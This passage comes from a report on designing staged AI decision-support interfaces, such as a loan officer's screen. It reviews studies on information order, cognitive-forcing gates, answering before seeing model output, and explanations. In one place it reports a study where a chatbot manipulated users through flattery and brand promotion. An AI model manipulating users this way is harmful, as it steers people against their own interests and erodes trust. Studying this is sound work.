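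| Output: the label "high risk" | 4 | 3 | 2 | It points towards refusal and gives no size for the risk |
| Confidence: 62% | 4 | 2 | 2 | It is precise, but the officer may anchor on it |
| Explanation: SHAP values | 3 | 4 | 3 | It invites a story about the applicant but adds no evidence about him |
| Error rates: 80 of 230 flagged applicants repaid | 3 | 2 | 2 | It shows how often this label is wrong |
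| Headline accuracy: 87% | 4 | 1 | 2 | It is easy to check, but sounds like a reason to accept any output |

The case data clearly comes first. The headline accuracy is the hardest item to place. It is objective, since anyone can recalculate it from the test results, and relevant, since it bears on how far to trust the model. Both are reasons to show it early. Its biasing power is a reason to show it late, because an officer who has just read "87% accurate" may treat the "high risk" label as nearly certain, although only 65% of such labels are right.

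A designer can sometimes resolve the conflict by changing the item instead of moving it. The screen could show the 65% in place of the 87%, or show the 87% beside the 80% that a rule labelling everyone low risk would achieve. Either change gives the officer less reason to accept the label automatically.

Some items of model information also depend on others, a problem that LSU-E's criteria don't cover. SHAP values break down a score, so they can't come before it. Error rates can come before the output, but only if the screen shows them for both labels. If the officer saw only the figure for "high risk" labels, she would guess which label was coming. The screen would show that "high risk" labels were right 65% of the time and "low risk" labels about 94%, since 720 of the 770 applicants whom the model labelled low risk in the bank's test repaid.

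### How early information affects trust in a model

Experiments with predictive models support the concern about headline accuracy. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told laypeople how accurate a model had been on earlier data, then measured how often they revised their own predictions to match the model's. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed for themselves affected how often they did this, and the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure. Experience can therefore correct an early impression, but a loan officer gets feedback so late that a misleading figure could influence her for a long time.

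The order in which people see a model's successes and mistakes also affects how much they rely on it. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, Nourani and colleagues (2021) varied whether users saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. Users who saw the strengths first relied on the system too readily and made more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do.

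A bank can choose the practice cases a loan officer sees before her first week, when it can't control which applicants arrive. If those cases mix correct and incorrect model outputs from the start, she should be less likely to form an early impression that the model is reliable or that it is unreliable. The order of cases may therefore deserve as much thought as the order of stages within each case.

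More recent evidence suggests that a confidence score can change people's perceptions without affecting their decisions. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people a suspect's face from a surveillance camera and three similar faces that facial recognition software had supposedly found, with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.21 on average, the middle one 3.58 and the lowest 3.20. But the 110 people who picked a culprit chose the three faces about equally often.

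Even the effect on perception is uncertain. The face with a score of 98 always came first, so its position may explain part of the difference. Participants also remembered the material poorly, and only 21 made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check. A rating of 4 for the biasing power of a confidence score is therefore cautious, and a designer with better evidence might lower it.

### Postponing information and withholding it

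LSU-E is based on the assumption that a biasing item does less harm if it comes late. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Bias is persistent*. The 308 participants, mostly newcomers to risk assessment, watched a short training video and then applied a checklist that uses a sexual offender's age at release and criminal record to predict whether he will reoffend. Such a checklist is a simple predictive model, so the experiment is closer to a staged model interface than most forensic research is.

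All participants assessed a fictional man who had received a four-year sentence for raping a colleague. The checklist put his risk below average, with a 12% chance of another violent offence within five years. Participants then stated whether their own assessment would be equal to that score, above it or below it. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions:

- One group saw only the facts that the checklist needed.
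- Another group also saw details that the checklist ignores, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim, before applying it.
- The remaining group saw those details only after applying the checklist and learning the correct result.

Participants departed from the score in 48% of cases when they never saw the extra details, 76% when they saw them at the start and 72% when they saw them later. Almost everyone who departed from the score rated the man as more dangerous. Of the 99 people who saw the details at the start, 56 used them to justify a higher rating, as did 53 of the 103 who saw them later.

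Oberlader and Verschuere analysed the results with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were about 21 times more likely if the extra details biased people than if they had no effect. They were 7.55 times more likely if postponing the details made no difference than if it reduced the bias. (The second figure was 6.45 when the researchers decided to stop recruiting.)

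The evidence against a benefit from postponing the details is weaker without the quarter of participants who applied the checklist incorrectly. Excluding them lowered the Bayes factor from 7.55 to 2.75. Of the remaining participants, 82% departed from the score when they saw the details early and 76% when they saw them late. A small benefit from postponing is therefore still possible, but withholding the details had a much larger effect, as only 41% departed from the score when they never saw them.

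Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride warned in a commentary that the study gave too pessimistic a picture of LSU-E. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere restate and respond to three of the commentary's objections.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride's most important objection is that LSU-E would have excluded the irrelevant details altogether instead of showing them later. Oberlader and Verschuere reply that this is rarely practical in risk assessment, because experts have little guidance on which facts are relevant and German law requires them to assess each case individually. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride also object that participants learned the correct score, which experts don't in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere reply that this gave everyone the same starting point. Finally, Kukucka and Quigley-McBride note that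 the design couldn't show how people's judgements changed as they read. Oberlader and Verschuere accept this and suggest asking future participants to think aloud.

The objection about exclusion is consistent with the results, since participants stayed closest to the score when they never saw the details. Postponing an item keeps it out of the earlier judgements only, so keeping it out of the final judgement requires withholding it. Dror similarly advises hiding irrelevant information but sequencing information that is both relevant and biasing.

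The experiment also left out the parts of LSU-E that protect an early judgement. Participants completed the checklist before they read the extra details, but they didn't record their own view of the risk, so they had no earlier assessment to defend or revise. They also had no rule for combining the score with the rest of the file. Oberlader and Verschuere suggest that rules on when and how far to depart from the score might make sequencing work. Without such rules, postponing the extra details may just put a vivid one right before the final answer, where it would often have the most influence according to the belief-adjustment model.

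A bank would still have to decide which facts are irrelevant. In the experiment, a fact was irrelevant if the checklist didn't use it. By that standard, the carpenter's letter about his hospital stay is irrelevant because the bank's model has no data on illness, even though the letter explains his missed payments. The bank should therefore judge relevance by whether a fact bears on repayment. It could then withhold the applicant's photograph, but not his letter.

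### Settling on an order

A designer could combine LSU-E with these findings in six steps:

1. State the decision and list every item that the interface could show for it.
2. Withhold anything with no bearing on the decision, especially if it is likely to bias people.
3. Put the evidence about the case first.
4. Ask at least two people to rate the remaining items separately on the three criteria, then discuss where they differ.
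5. Arrange the items by their ratings, but keep each explanation after the output it explains. If the criteria conflict, try rewording the item before moving it.
6. Decide how the system will record changes of mind and which changes need a second opinion.

For the carpenter's loan, these steps leave at least two reasonable orders. Both leave out his photograph and replace the overall accuracy figure with error rates for each label.

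| Stage | Model's record last | Model's record before the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application and letter | Application and letter |
| 2 | Score of 62%, "high risk" | "High risk" labels are right 65% of the time, "low risk" labels 94% |
| 3 | SHAP values | Score of 62%, "high risk" |
| 4 | How often each label is right | SHAP values |

Putting the record last prevents general claims about the model from influencing the officer's first reading of the score. It also means she sees the error rates when she has a particular label to question. The drawback is a possible recency effect. She may give the record too much weight because she sees it last, although it adds almost nothing to what she knows about the carpenter's chances. If the model is well calibrated, his score already implies a 38% chance that he will repay, and about 35% of flagged applicants repaid.

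If the record comes before the score, the officer already knows how often a "high risk" label is wrong when she sees one. She finishes with the SHAP values, where her knowledge of the hospital stay is most useful. But the 94% figure might lead her to accept "low risk" labels with little thought, much as stated accuracy affected people in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. She would probably also soon stop reading two percentages that rarely change.

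The better order may depend on the officer's experience. A new officer doesn't yet know how reliable the labels are, so she has more to gain from seeing the record before the score. For an officer who has used the model for months, the bank could take the record out of the sequence and show it only when the error rates change.

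## Deciding what the person must do before the next stage opens

After settling the order of the stages, a designer has to decide what the person must do to move from one to the next. The requirement can be as small as a click or as demanding as a written justification. Experiments give only partial support to the idea that requiring more work produces better decisions. Asking people for a judgement before showing them the model's output makes them rely on the model less, both when it is wrong and when it is right.

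### From a click to a written reason

The least demanding requirement is a click on a "Continue" button. It lets the loan officer set her own pace and shows that the stage appeared on her screen. But she can click without reading, and someone who handles forty applications a day will soon do so out of habit.

A timed delay disables the button that opens the next stage for perhaps ten seconds. The person can't get there sooner by rushing, so they may use the time to read, or they may look at their phone. Research on security warnings suggests that short blocks can work. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which temporarily blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed choice. It also notes that people stop paying attention to repeated warnings, though varying a warning's appearance slows this.

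A comprehension question checks whether she took in the facts on the screen. After the error rates, the question could be "How many of the 230 applicants labelled 'high risk' repaid?" She can answer by finding the figure of 80, without considering what it means for the carpenter. If the question is multiple choice and allows repeated attempts, she can reach the next stage by eliminating wrong answers.

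Asking for a prediction makes it harder to look up the answer, which isn't on the screen yet. Before the calibration plot opens, the officer might estimate how many of every 100 applicants with scores near 62% defaulted. If she enters 62 and the plot shows 45, she learns that the model overstates the risk for applicants like the carpenter. She can still avoid thinking by copying the score into the box every time. None of the forcing experiments described below tested this gate, so the case for it is based only on reasoning.

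Requiring a provisional judgement, such as "grant, fairly sure", makes the decision-maker commit to an answer before she can go on. But if she can revise it without consequence, she may enter "grant" for everyone and wait to decide until she sees the score.

The most demanding requirement is that the person write a reason for their answer before the next stage opens. They have to name the facts behind the answer, which a colleague can then check. But they can paste "stable income, good history" into every file, and a minimum length doesn't prevent this because they can paste a longer sentence. Even a sincere reason may only defend their first impression.

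### Cognitive forcing in AI assistance

Cognitive forcing functions are meant to make people stop and think at the moment of decision. The idea came to AI from medicine, where clinicians use checklists, diagnostic time-outs and prompts to rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted these functions to AI assistance and tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people.

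Participants saw a photograph of a meal. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less carbohydrate but a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, one of them with a confidence statement when the system was uncertain. Three forcing designs held the suggestion back:

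- In the "on demand" design, people saw it only if they pressed a button.
- In the "update" design, people made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could revise.
- In the "wait" design, people spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how people did on the first part of the task, finding the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
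|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but it didn't make people more accurate overall. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and a rough calculation from adjusted averages implies that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. This suggests that forcing made people reject some good advice along with the bad. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

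The benefit was also less clear for the whole task, which required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 9%, but the drop in overreliance, from 30% to 26%, was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether recording an answer works better than waiting or pressing a button.

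Participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 for complexity on a five-point scale, against 2.64 for the simpler designs. On average, they also trusted and preferred the forcing designs slightly less, but not significantly. Participants who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A bank that chose its gates by surveying its officers could therefore end up with the ones that protect them least from the AI's errors.

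Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing may widen the gap between people high and low in need for cognition. The evidence for this is mixed, because both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, rising from 8% to 29% in one group and from 9% to 26% in the other. The analysis also tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. People high in need for cognition did, however, like the forcing designs less and trust the AI less when using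 them, while people low in it rated both kinds of design about equally.

### Later tests of forcing

Later experiments have varied what a gate makes people think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied AI writing tools that show a plan before producing a draft. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group only had to click "Proceed" before giving a final assessment. A second group identified an assumption behind a step of the plan. A third chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed, and a fourth did both.

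People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed plans least often, and people who considered a failed step accepted them most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed". So the experiment doesn't show that either question works better than a click.

Another analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks. In that analysis, the people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, although their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of the four groups. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, so one of them may contain a reporting error.

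The questions did at least direct people's attention. Because the questions had no right or wrong answers, participants could have chosen anything and moved on, but on average they explored more than the one required step of the plan. In interviews with 12 other people, the questions led some to return to parts of the plan and source documents they had skipped. One interviewee complained that considering a failed step "interrupted my thought process".

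Requiring people to reply to a warning in writing may add little to the warning itself. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. Without any protection, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either of the others. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm from writing.

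In an experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues (2026), 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to the summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that extra thought helps only when people can check the advice against something. In the meal experiment, participants could see in the photograph the bread that the AI had missed. A short description of a stranger in crisis may not give people a comparable way to tell that a recommendation is biased.

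In such cases, it may help if the advice describes the case instead of recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental-health crisis. Recommendations from a biased system led both groups to choose the police more often when the crisis involved an African-American or Muslim man. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI. A bank could show "62% predicted chance of default" instead of "refuse", which would take the officer no extra time.

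Withholding part of the help can also force people to think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 to correct short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that showing the complete solution reduced it more. A designer should therefore compare any gate with a display that makes the model's mistakes easier to see.

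### Answering before the output appears

A designer may ask the officer for her judgement before showing her the model's output, to prevent anchoring, but she may then be reluctant to give up her view when the model is right.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who typically had about nine years' experience. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this information together with the X-ray. The other eight completed their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's output and could revise their diagnosis.

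The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, on 89% of findings compared with 91%. Both figures are high mainly because most findings were absent from most of the dogs. The gap was larger for findings that the AI had flagged, of which radiologists who answered first marked 65% as present and those who saw the AI from the start marked 71%. Almost all of this difference came from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health. For critical findings the figures were 65% and 67%, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over them whatever the AI showed.

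Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The evidence is clearest for findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least, because the correct answer was most reliable there. When the AI was right about these findings, radiologists who answered first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. When the AI was wrong, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62%. Across all findings, accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for those who didn't, a difference too small for this experiment to establish. The AI alone reached 94%, so closer agreement with it would tend to raise accuracy slightly. With a less accurate model, closer agreement could lower accuracy.

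Radiologists who had answered first rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, as returning to an interrupted task does. They also cite research showing that people regret reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improves the result.

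Radiologists who answered first were also less likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they saw a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's view in 6% of cases, against 11% for the others. For critical findings, the rates were 9% and 22%. This is a drawback, because a disagreement between an expert and a fairly accurate model is a good reason to ask someone else. When the radiologist and the AI agreed that a finding was present, those who answered first asked for a second opinion more often, in 3% of cases against 1% for the others.

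Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The first group also rated it lower for speeding up their work, though both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. They had already done the work the AI might have saved them by the time its answer appeared.

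Unlike in real practice, the radiologists in the experiment had a single image of each animal and no medical history, and they knew that their answers wouldn't affect treatment. The answer form may also have encouraged haste. Every likelihood slider started at 0%, and about three-quarters of the answers stayed there. Many of those findings were absent, but Fogliato and colleagues note that some radiologists may not have bothered to move the slider. A gate that asks for a judgement should therefore start with a blank answer.

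Experiments with laypeople have found little difference between answering before seeing the model's output and answering after. Fogliato and colleagues describe two of these studies. In a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, answering first improved predictions slightly. A 2021 study by Fogliato and other colleagues found no difference in anchoring or performance.

Many newer studies have every participant answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, so they can't show what effect the order itself has. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) used this design with 108 people who answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. For each question, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, then saw it again with an added aid such as an explanation or a confidence level.

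Answering first gave these people limited protection against wrong suggestions. People who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). People who started with a wrong answer and then saw a correct suggestion switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right in about 78% of cases.

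These people changed their answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the AI systems differed, but expertise is a plausible explanation. A specialist has reasons for a first diagnosis, while a layperson may have only guessed. If expertise is the reason, then among loan officers who answer before seeing the score, experienced officers are more likely to ignore a correct score and new officers are more likely to abandon a correct judgement.

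Answering first also can't protect people who make the same mistake as the model. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations about mental-health triage more, and accepted them more often, when the advice matched their own judgement. An officer who has written "refuse" and then sees "high risk" may take the score as independent confirmation, even if she and the model both gave too much weight to the same two missed payments. Recording her judgement first makes the agreement more noticeable, so it could increase her confidence in a shared error.

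### How an interim answer can change the final one

A provisional judgement may also affect how people respond to later evidence. Legal researchers have studied this because judges sometimes give a preliminary view. German law, for example, requires a judge to assess the evidence provisionally before a criminal case can go to trial.

In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) found no sign that stating a preliminary view affects how people weigh evidence. In two studies, 221 and 332 people read an invented case in which a company accused an employee of stealing money from its safe. Some stopped halfway through the evidence to state which verdict they were leaning towards, and were reminded that they could change their minds, while the others read straight through. In both studies, later evidence had more influence than earlier evidence, and stating a leaning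 neither strengthened nor weakened this recency effect. However, the first study had only about 55 people in each group, so a modest influence could have gone unnoticed.

*Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect. The participants were 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 laypeople in Poland, who read summaries of six real criminal cases. In each case, one half of the evidence pointed to guilt and the other half to innocence. Participants rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 at the end, and for three of their cases they also gave a rating after the first half.

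People who gave an interim rating shifted their final rating further towards the later evidence. If the first half pointed to guilt and the second to innocence, people who had rated the first half gave final ratings closer to innocence than people who had only read it. The reverse happened when the evidence of innocence came first. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the evaluation bias and found no clear evidence that it was weaker in judges than in laypeople. It was smaller than the ordinary recency effect, which also appeared in every group. Participants did the task at home on paper, so nobody could check that they followed the instructions, but a later laboratory study found both effects again.

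Other research suggests that an interim judgement can make people stick to their first view. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which people with a tentative verdict interpreted new evidence as supporting it. They also cite a 2016 study in which people who gave more interim judgements were less likely to abandon their initial belief about a suspect.

The two main experiments differed in ways that might explain their results. Engel and colleagues asked participants to choose between guilty and not guilty, while Wojciechowski and colleagues asked for a rating on a scale. Marking 8 out of 10 may make the contrast with the next piece of evidence more obvious than choosing "guilty" does. The Polish cases always switched from one side to the other, whereas half of the participants in the first German study saw evidence that alternated between the two sides. Neither experiment tested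 these explanations.

A staged model interface resembles these trials only if it asks for a judgement when part of the case is still missing. The radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues saw the whole X-ray before they answered, then received advice about the same image. They barely changed their minds, while people who rated half a trial overreacted to the other half. It is therefore probably safest to ask the officer for a provisional judgement after she has read the entire application and before she sees the score. If the interface asked her to rate the application before showing her the carpenter's letter, it would risk the evaluation bias without protecting her from anchoring on the model's output.

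Asking again after every later stage would add to the risk. Engel and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which people who judged guilt after every item always gave more weight to recent evidence. People who judged only at the end showed this recency effect only if they had received background information. In Qiao and Lagnado's mock trial, frequent ratings were also associated with a recency effect. The bank in the loan example logged three answers, but two would be safer for everyday use, one before the score and one at the end with all the information on the screen.

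### Matching the gate to the stakes and the workload

A gate that works well once may fail on the fortieth application of the day. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to tolerate more friction than people making routine decisions, who usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. But problems remain even when the stakes are high. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing can sometimes worsen people's bias towards automated advice, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. How often a person meets a gate therefore matters as much as the importance of each decision.

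The suggestions below apply this reasoning to the bank. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and no experiment has compared them as a set.

| Situation | Suggested gate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that seldom change, such as error rates | A click, plus a comprehension question when the figures change | Officers would soon know the answer by heart |
| Routine application | One quick provisional judgement before the score | It limits anchoring and takes a few seconds |
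| Large loan, or strong disagreement with the model | A written reason or a colleague's opinion | A mistake costs more, and such cases are less common |
| Decision to adopt a model | Written predictions and reasons from each committee member | The decision is rare and affects every later applicant |

Keeping the heavier gates for a few cases saves a lot of time. If each reason takes one minute to write, writing one for every application would take the officer forty minutes a day, while writing them for only five applications would take five. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose using forcing only where a system predicts that it will improve the decision, taking into account the model's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also uses need for cognition to adapt the support people receive.

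Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for a written reason when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI on a critical finding. At a bank, this rule would make disagreeing more work than agreeing, so a tired officer could avoid writing by accepting the score. It would also miss every case where she and the model made the same mistake. The bank could reduce both problems by also requiring reasons for a random sample of cases where she agrees with the model.

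The timing of a gate matters too. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people are more likely to ignore a warning that interrupts them mid-task than one that appears at a quieter moment. The provisional judgement should therefore appear when the officer reaches the end of the application, not while she is still reading it. If the bank's logs show that she answers within a second or two, or pastes the same reason into every file, the gate has stopped working and the bank should change or remove it.

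## Adding explanations and diagnostic plots after the output

After the loan officer has recorded a first judgement and seen the score, a designer can add more stages, such as a breakdown of the score or a calibration plot. Each one takes time to read, so the designer needs to know what it adds to the earlier stages. The most direct experiment on this question found that the model's answer made people more accurate, and that the explanation shown afterwards made them more confident but no more accurate.

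### What an explanation adds to an answer

In that experiment, by Cohen and colleagues, 27 master's students in technical subjects solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed eight panels that followed a hidden rule, and the student picked the missing ninth from eight options. Students first answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by its explanation, and could change their answer and rating after each. Their pay depended on how many puzzles they got right.

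Each student worked through two blocks of up to eight puzzles. In one block, the explanation was a few lines of reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the language model that had also supplied the answer. In the other, it was a heatmap of the puzzle areas that most affected the answer of DCNet, a neural network for solving such puzzles.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
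| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised the students' accuracy by almost 13 percentage points but hardly changed their confidence. Adding the explanation then raised confidence by a small but statistically significant 0.2 points, with little change in accuracy. A designer who measured only confidence would therefore have kept the explanation and seen no value in the answer.

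Each student answered the same puzzle three times, and comparing those answers separates the effect of the model's answer from the effect of its explanation. If the two had appeared together, accuracy would have risen from 37% to about 49%, and part of that gain might have been attributed to the explanation. Because students answered again before seeing the explanation, any later change must come from the explanation or from the extra chance to think. The experiment can't separate those two causes, since no group answered a third time without an explanation. Some of the added confidence may have come simply from looking at the puzzle again.

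The average could also stay the same if explanations helped people notice the AI's mistakes but led them to reject its correct answers. Cohen and colleagues looked for this in the 206 cases where a student's first answer differed from the AI's. The AI was wrong in 98 of these cases (counts here are calculated from the reported percentages), and students gave 33 correct answers both before and after the explanation. In the other 108 cases, the AI was right, and the number of correct answers fell from 70 to 67. The explanations didn't help students catch the AI's errors or persuade those who had rejected its correct answers to accept them.

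By then, many students had probably made up their minds. Students switched to the AI's conflicting answer 82% of the time when they had given their first answer the lowest confidence rating, and 36% of the time when they had given it the highest. If an explanation comes after this choice, students have to reconsider the choice to use it, which may be harder than using the explanation to decide in the first place.

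The experiment had only 27 participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit or harm from explanations, and Cohen and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many they needed. A block ended early once a student had disagreed with the AI four times, so students who often disagreed solved fewer puzzles. The screen also gave the AI's past accuracy as about 76%, which roughly combined DCNet's 87.9% on its test puzzles with Claude's 10 out of 16. Students therefore had too little reason to trust DCNet and too much reason to trust Claude.

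For a designer, the most important limitation is that no group saw everything at once. The results show what an explanation adds after people have seen the answer and responded to it, but not whether this order works better or worse than a single screen, where some students might have read the explanation before settling on an answer.

### Explanations that a reader can check

The type of problem also matters. The puzzles were visual, so students had to translate a written explanation into shapes and positions. In the same team's later experiment, which had no stages, written explanations did improve accuracy on verbal logic problems.

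Explanations may help most when people can check each step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to check an AI system's solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a deliberate error. One group read the solutions as ordinary text, and another clicked through the same text one step at a time. A third group saw the reasoning as simplified computer code, and a fourth saw it as a diagram.

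Students found the faulty step 66% of the time when they read ordinary text, 79% when they clicked through it, 80% with the code and 85% with the diagram. All four groups took about a minute per problem. Students correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong 73.5% of the time with ordinary text and 81% to 86% of the time with the other formats. This measure is less informative, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%.

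The comparison changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of staging. All three alternatives also had colour-coded numbers, a summary of the problem and a layout that kept the problem beside the solution. The code version did not limit the display to one step at a time, yet students found errors with it about as often as with the stepped text. Showing one step at a time may therefore explain little of the gain.

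A loan officer can check only part of a SHAP explanation. She can confirm that the carpenter missed two payments, and she knows from his letter why he did. But she can't check whether the missed payments should add 30 points to his predicted risk, the way she could check arithmetic. A designer could make the explanation easier to verify by showing the record behind each bar, such as the dates and amounts of the missed payments.

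### Several plots, in turn or all together

When a model comes with more than one plot, the designer must also decide whether to show them one at a time or together. Abarca and colleagues compared the two arrangements on DashAI, a platform for building predictive models without writing code. Their 20 participants, half novices and half experts in machine learning, worked with a partial dependence plot, permutation feature importance and SHAP values. Ten generated and studied the three explanations one after another, and the other ten did so together.

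Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the two groups (U = 38, p = 0.38). U is calculated by comparing every person in one group with every person in the other, which makes 100 pairs here. One group gave the higher rating in 38 pairs and the other in 62, counting ties as half each. U alone doesn't show which arrangement was rated higher.

A result like this can't establish that the arrangements are equally good. With ten people in each group, the split would have had to reach about 77 to 23 to be statistically significant. If people really do prefer one arrangement by half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized difference, an experiment of this size would detect it less than one time in five. Abarca and colleagues would have needed about 64 people in each group to detect it four times in five.

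The study measured satisfaction, not the quality of decisions, so even a larger version would leave the main question open. The groups also differed little, because everyone's tasks ended with a comparison of the three explanations. The differences in difficulty between the plots may be more useful to designers. All 20 participants completed the task on permutation importance, 18 completed the one on partial dependence, and 16 completed the one on SHAP values. If this pattern holds elsewhere, SHAP values need the most introduction, although a sequence about a single applicant often starts with them.

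The interviews in *Explanation Navigator* followed people's reasoning more closely. Nine people with no training in machine learning studied why a model had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. They saw three explanations, one at a time: SHAP values; a counterfactual explanation, which lists the smallest changes that would have raised the score to a target; and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which resemble partial dependence plots but describe a single applicant.

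After two minutes with each explanation, participants answered the same four questions, including which features had mattered most and what Alex could change. No explanation could answer all four. Participants read the displayed information correctly, but when it didn't answer a question, they rarely noticed and made assumptions instead.

| Explanation | What it shows | What people wrongly read into it |
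|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | How much each current value raised or lowered the score | Which way to change each value (4 of 9 people) |
| Counterfactual | The smallest changes that would reach the target score | Which features mattered most to the original score (7 of 9) |
| ICE curves | How the score would change if one feature changed | Which features mattered most to the original score (9 of 9) |

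One participant saw three negative SHAP values and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". The carpenter's case shows why this doesn't follow. His nine years in business subtract 8 points from his predicted risk compared with an average applicant. The bar describes only the value he has now, so an officer can't infer from it that a tenth year would lower his predicted risk further.

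Participants then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard. It contained the correct answer to every question, but early misreadings often persisted. People tended to choose one explanation they found intuitive and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the features by the steepness of the ICE curves, saw a similar ranking in the SHAP values, and took the agreement as proof that steepness measures importance. Another participant couldn't make sense of the SHAP values and ignored them. A chatbot that supplied further explanations on request didn't reliably correct the misreadings either.

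These interviews don't prove that showing explanations one at a time caused the problem. All nine people followed the same order, so no group started with the dashboard. The method may also have strengthened the early misreadings, because participants had to answer questions that the explanation in front of them couldn't settle and then justify their answers aloud.

The interviews weaken the argument that a final screen showing all the stages together would correct earlier misreadings. Such a screen may reduce the influence of whatever came last, but an officer who misread a plot two stages earlier may misread it again.

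### Starting with a simple answer

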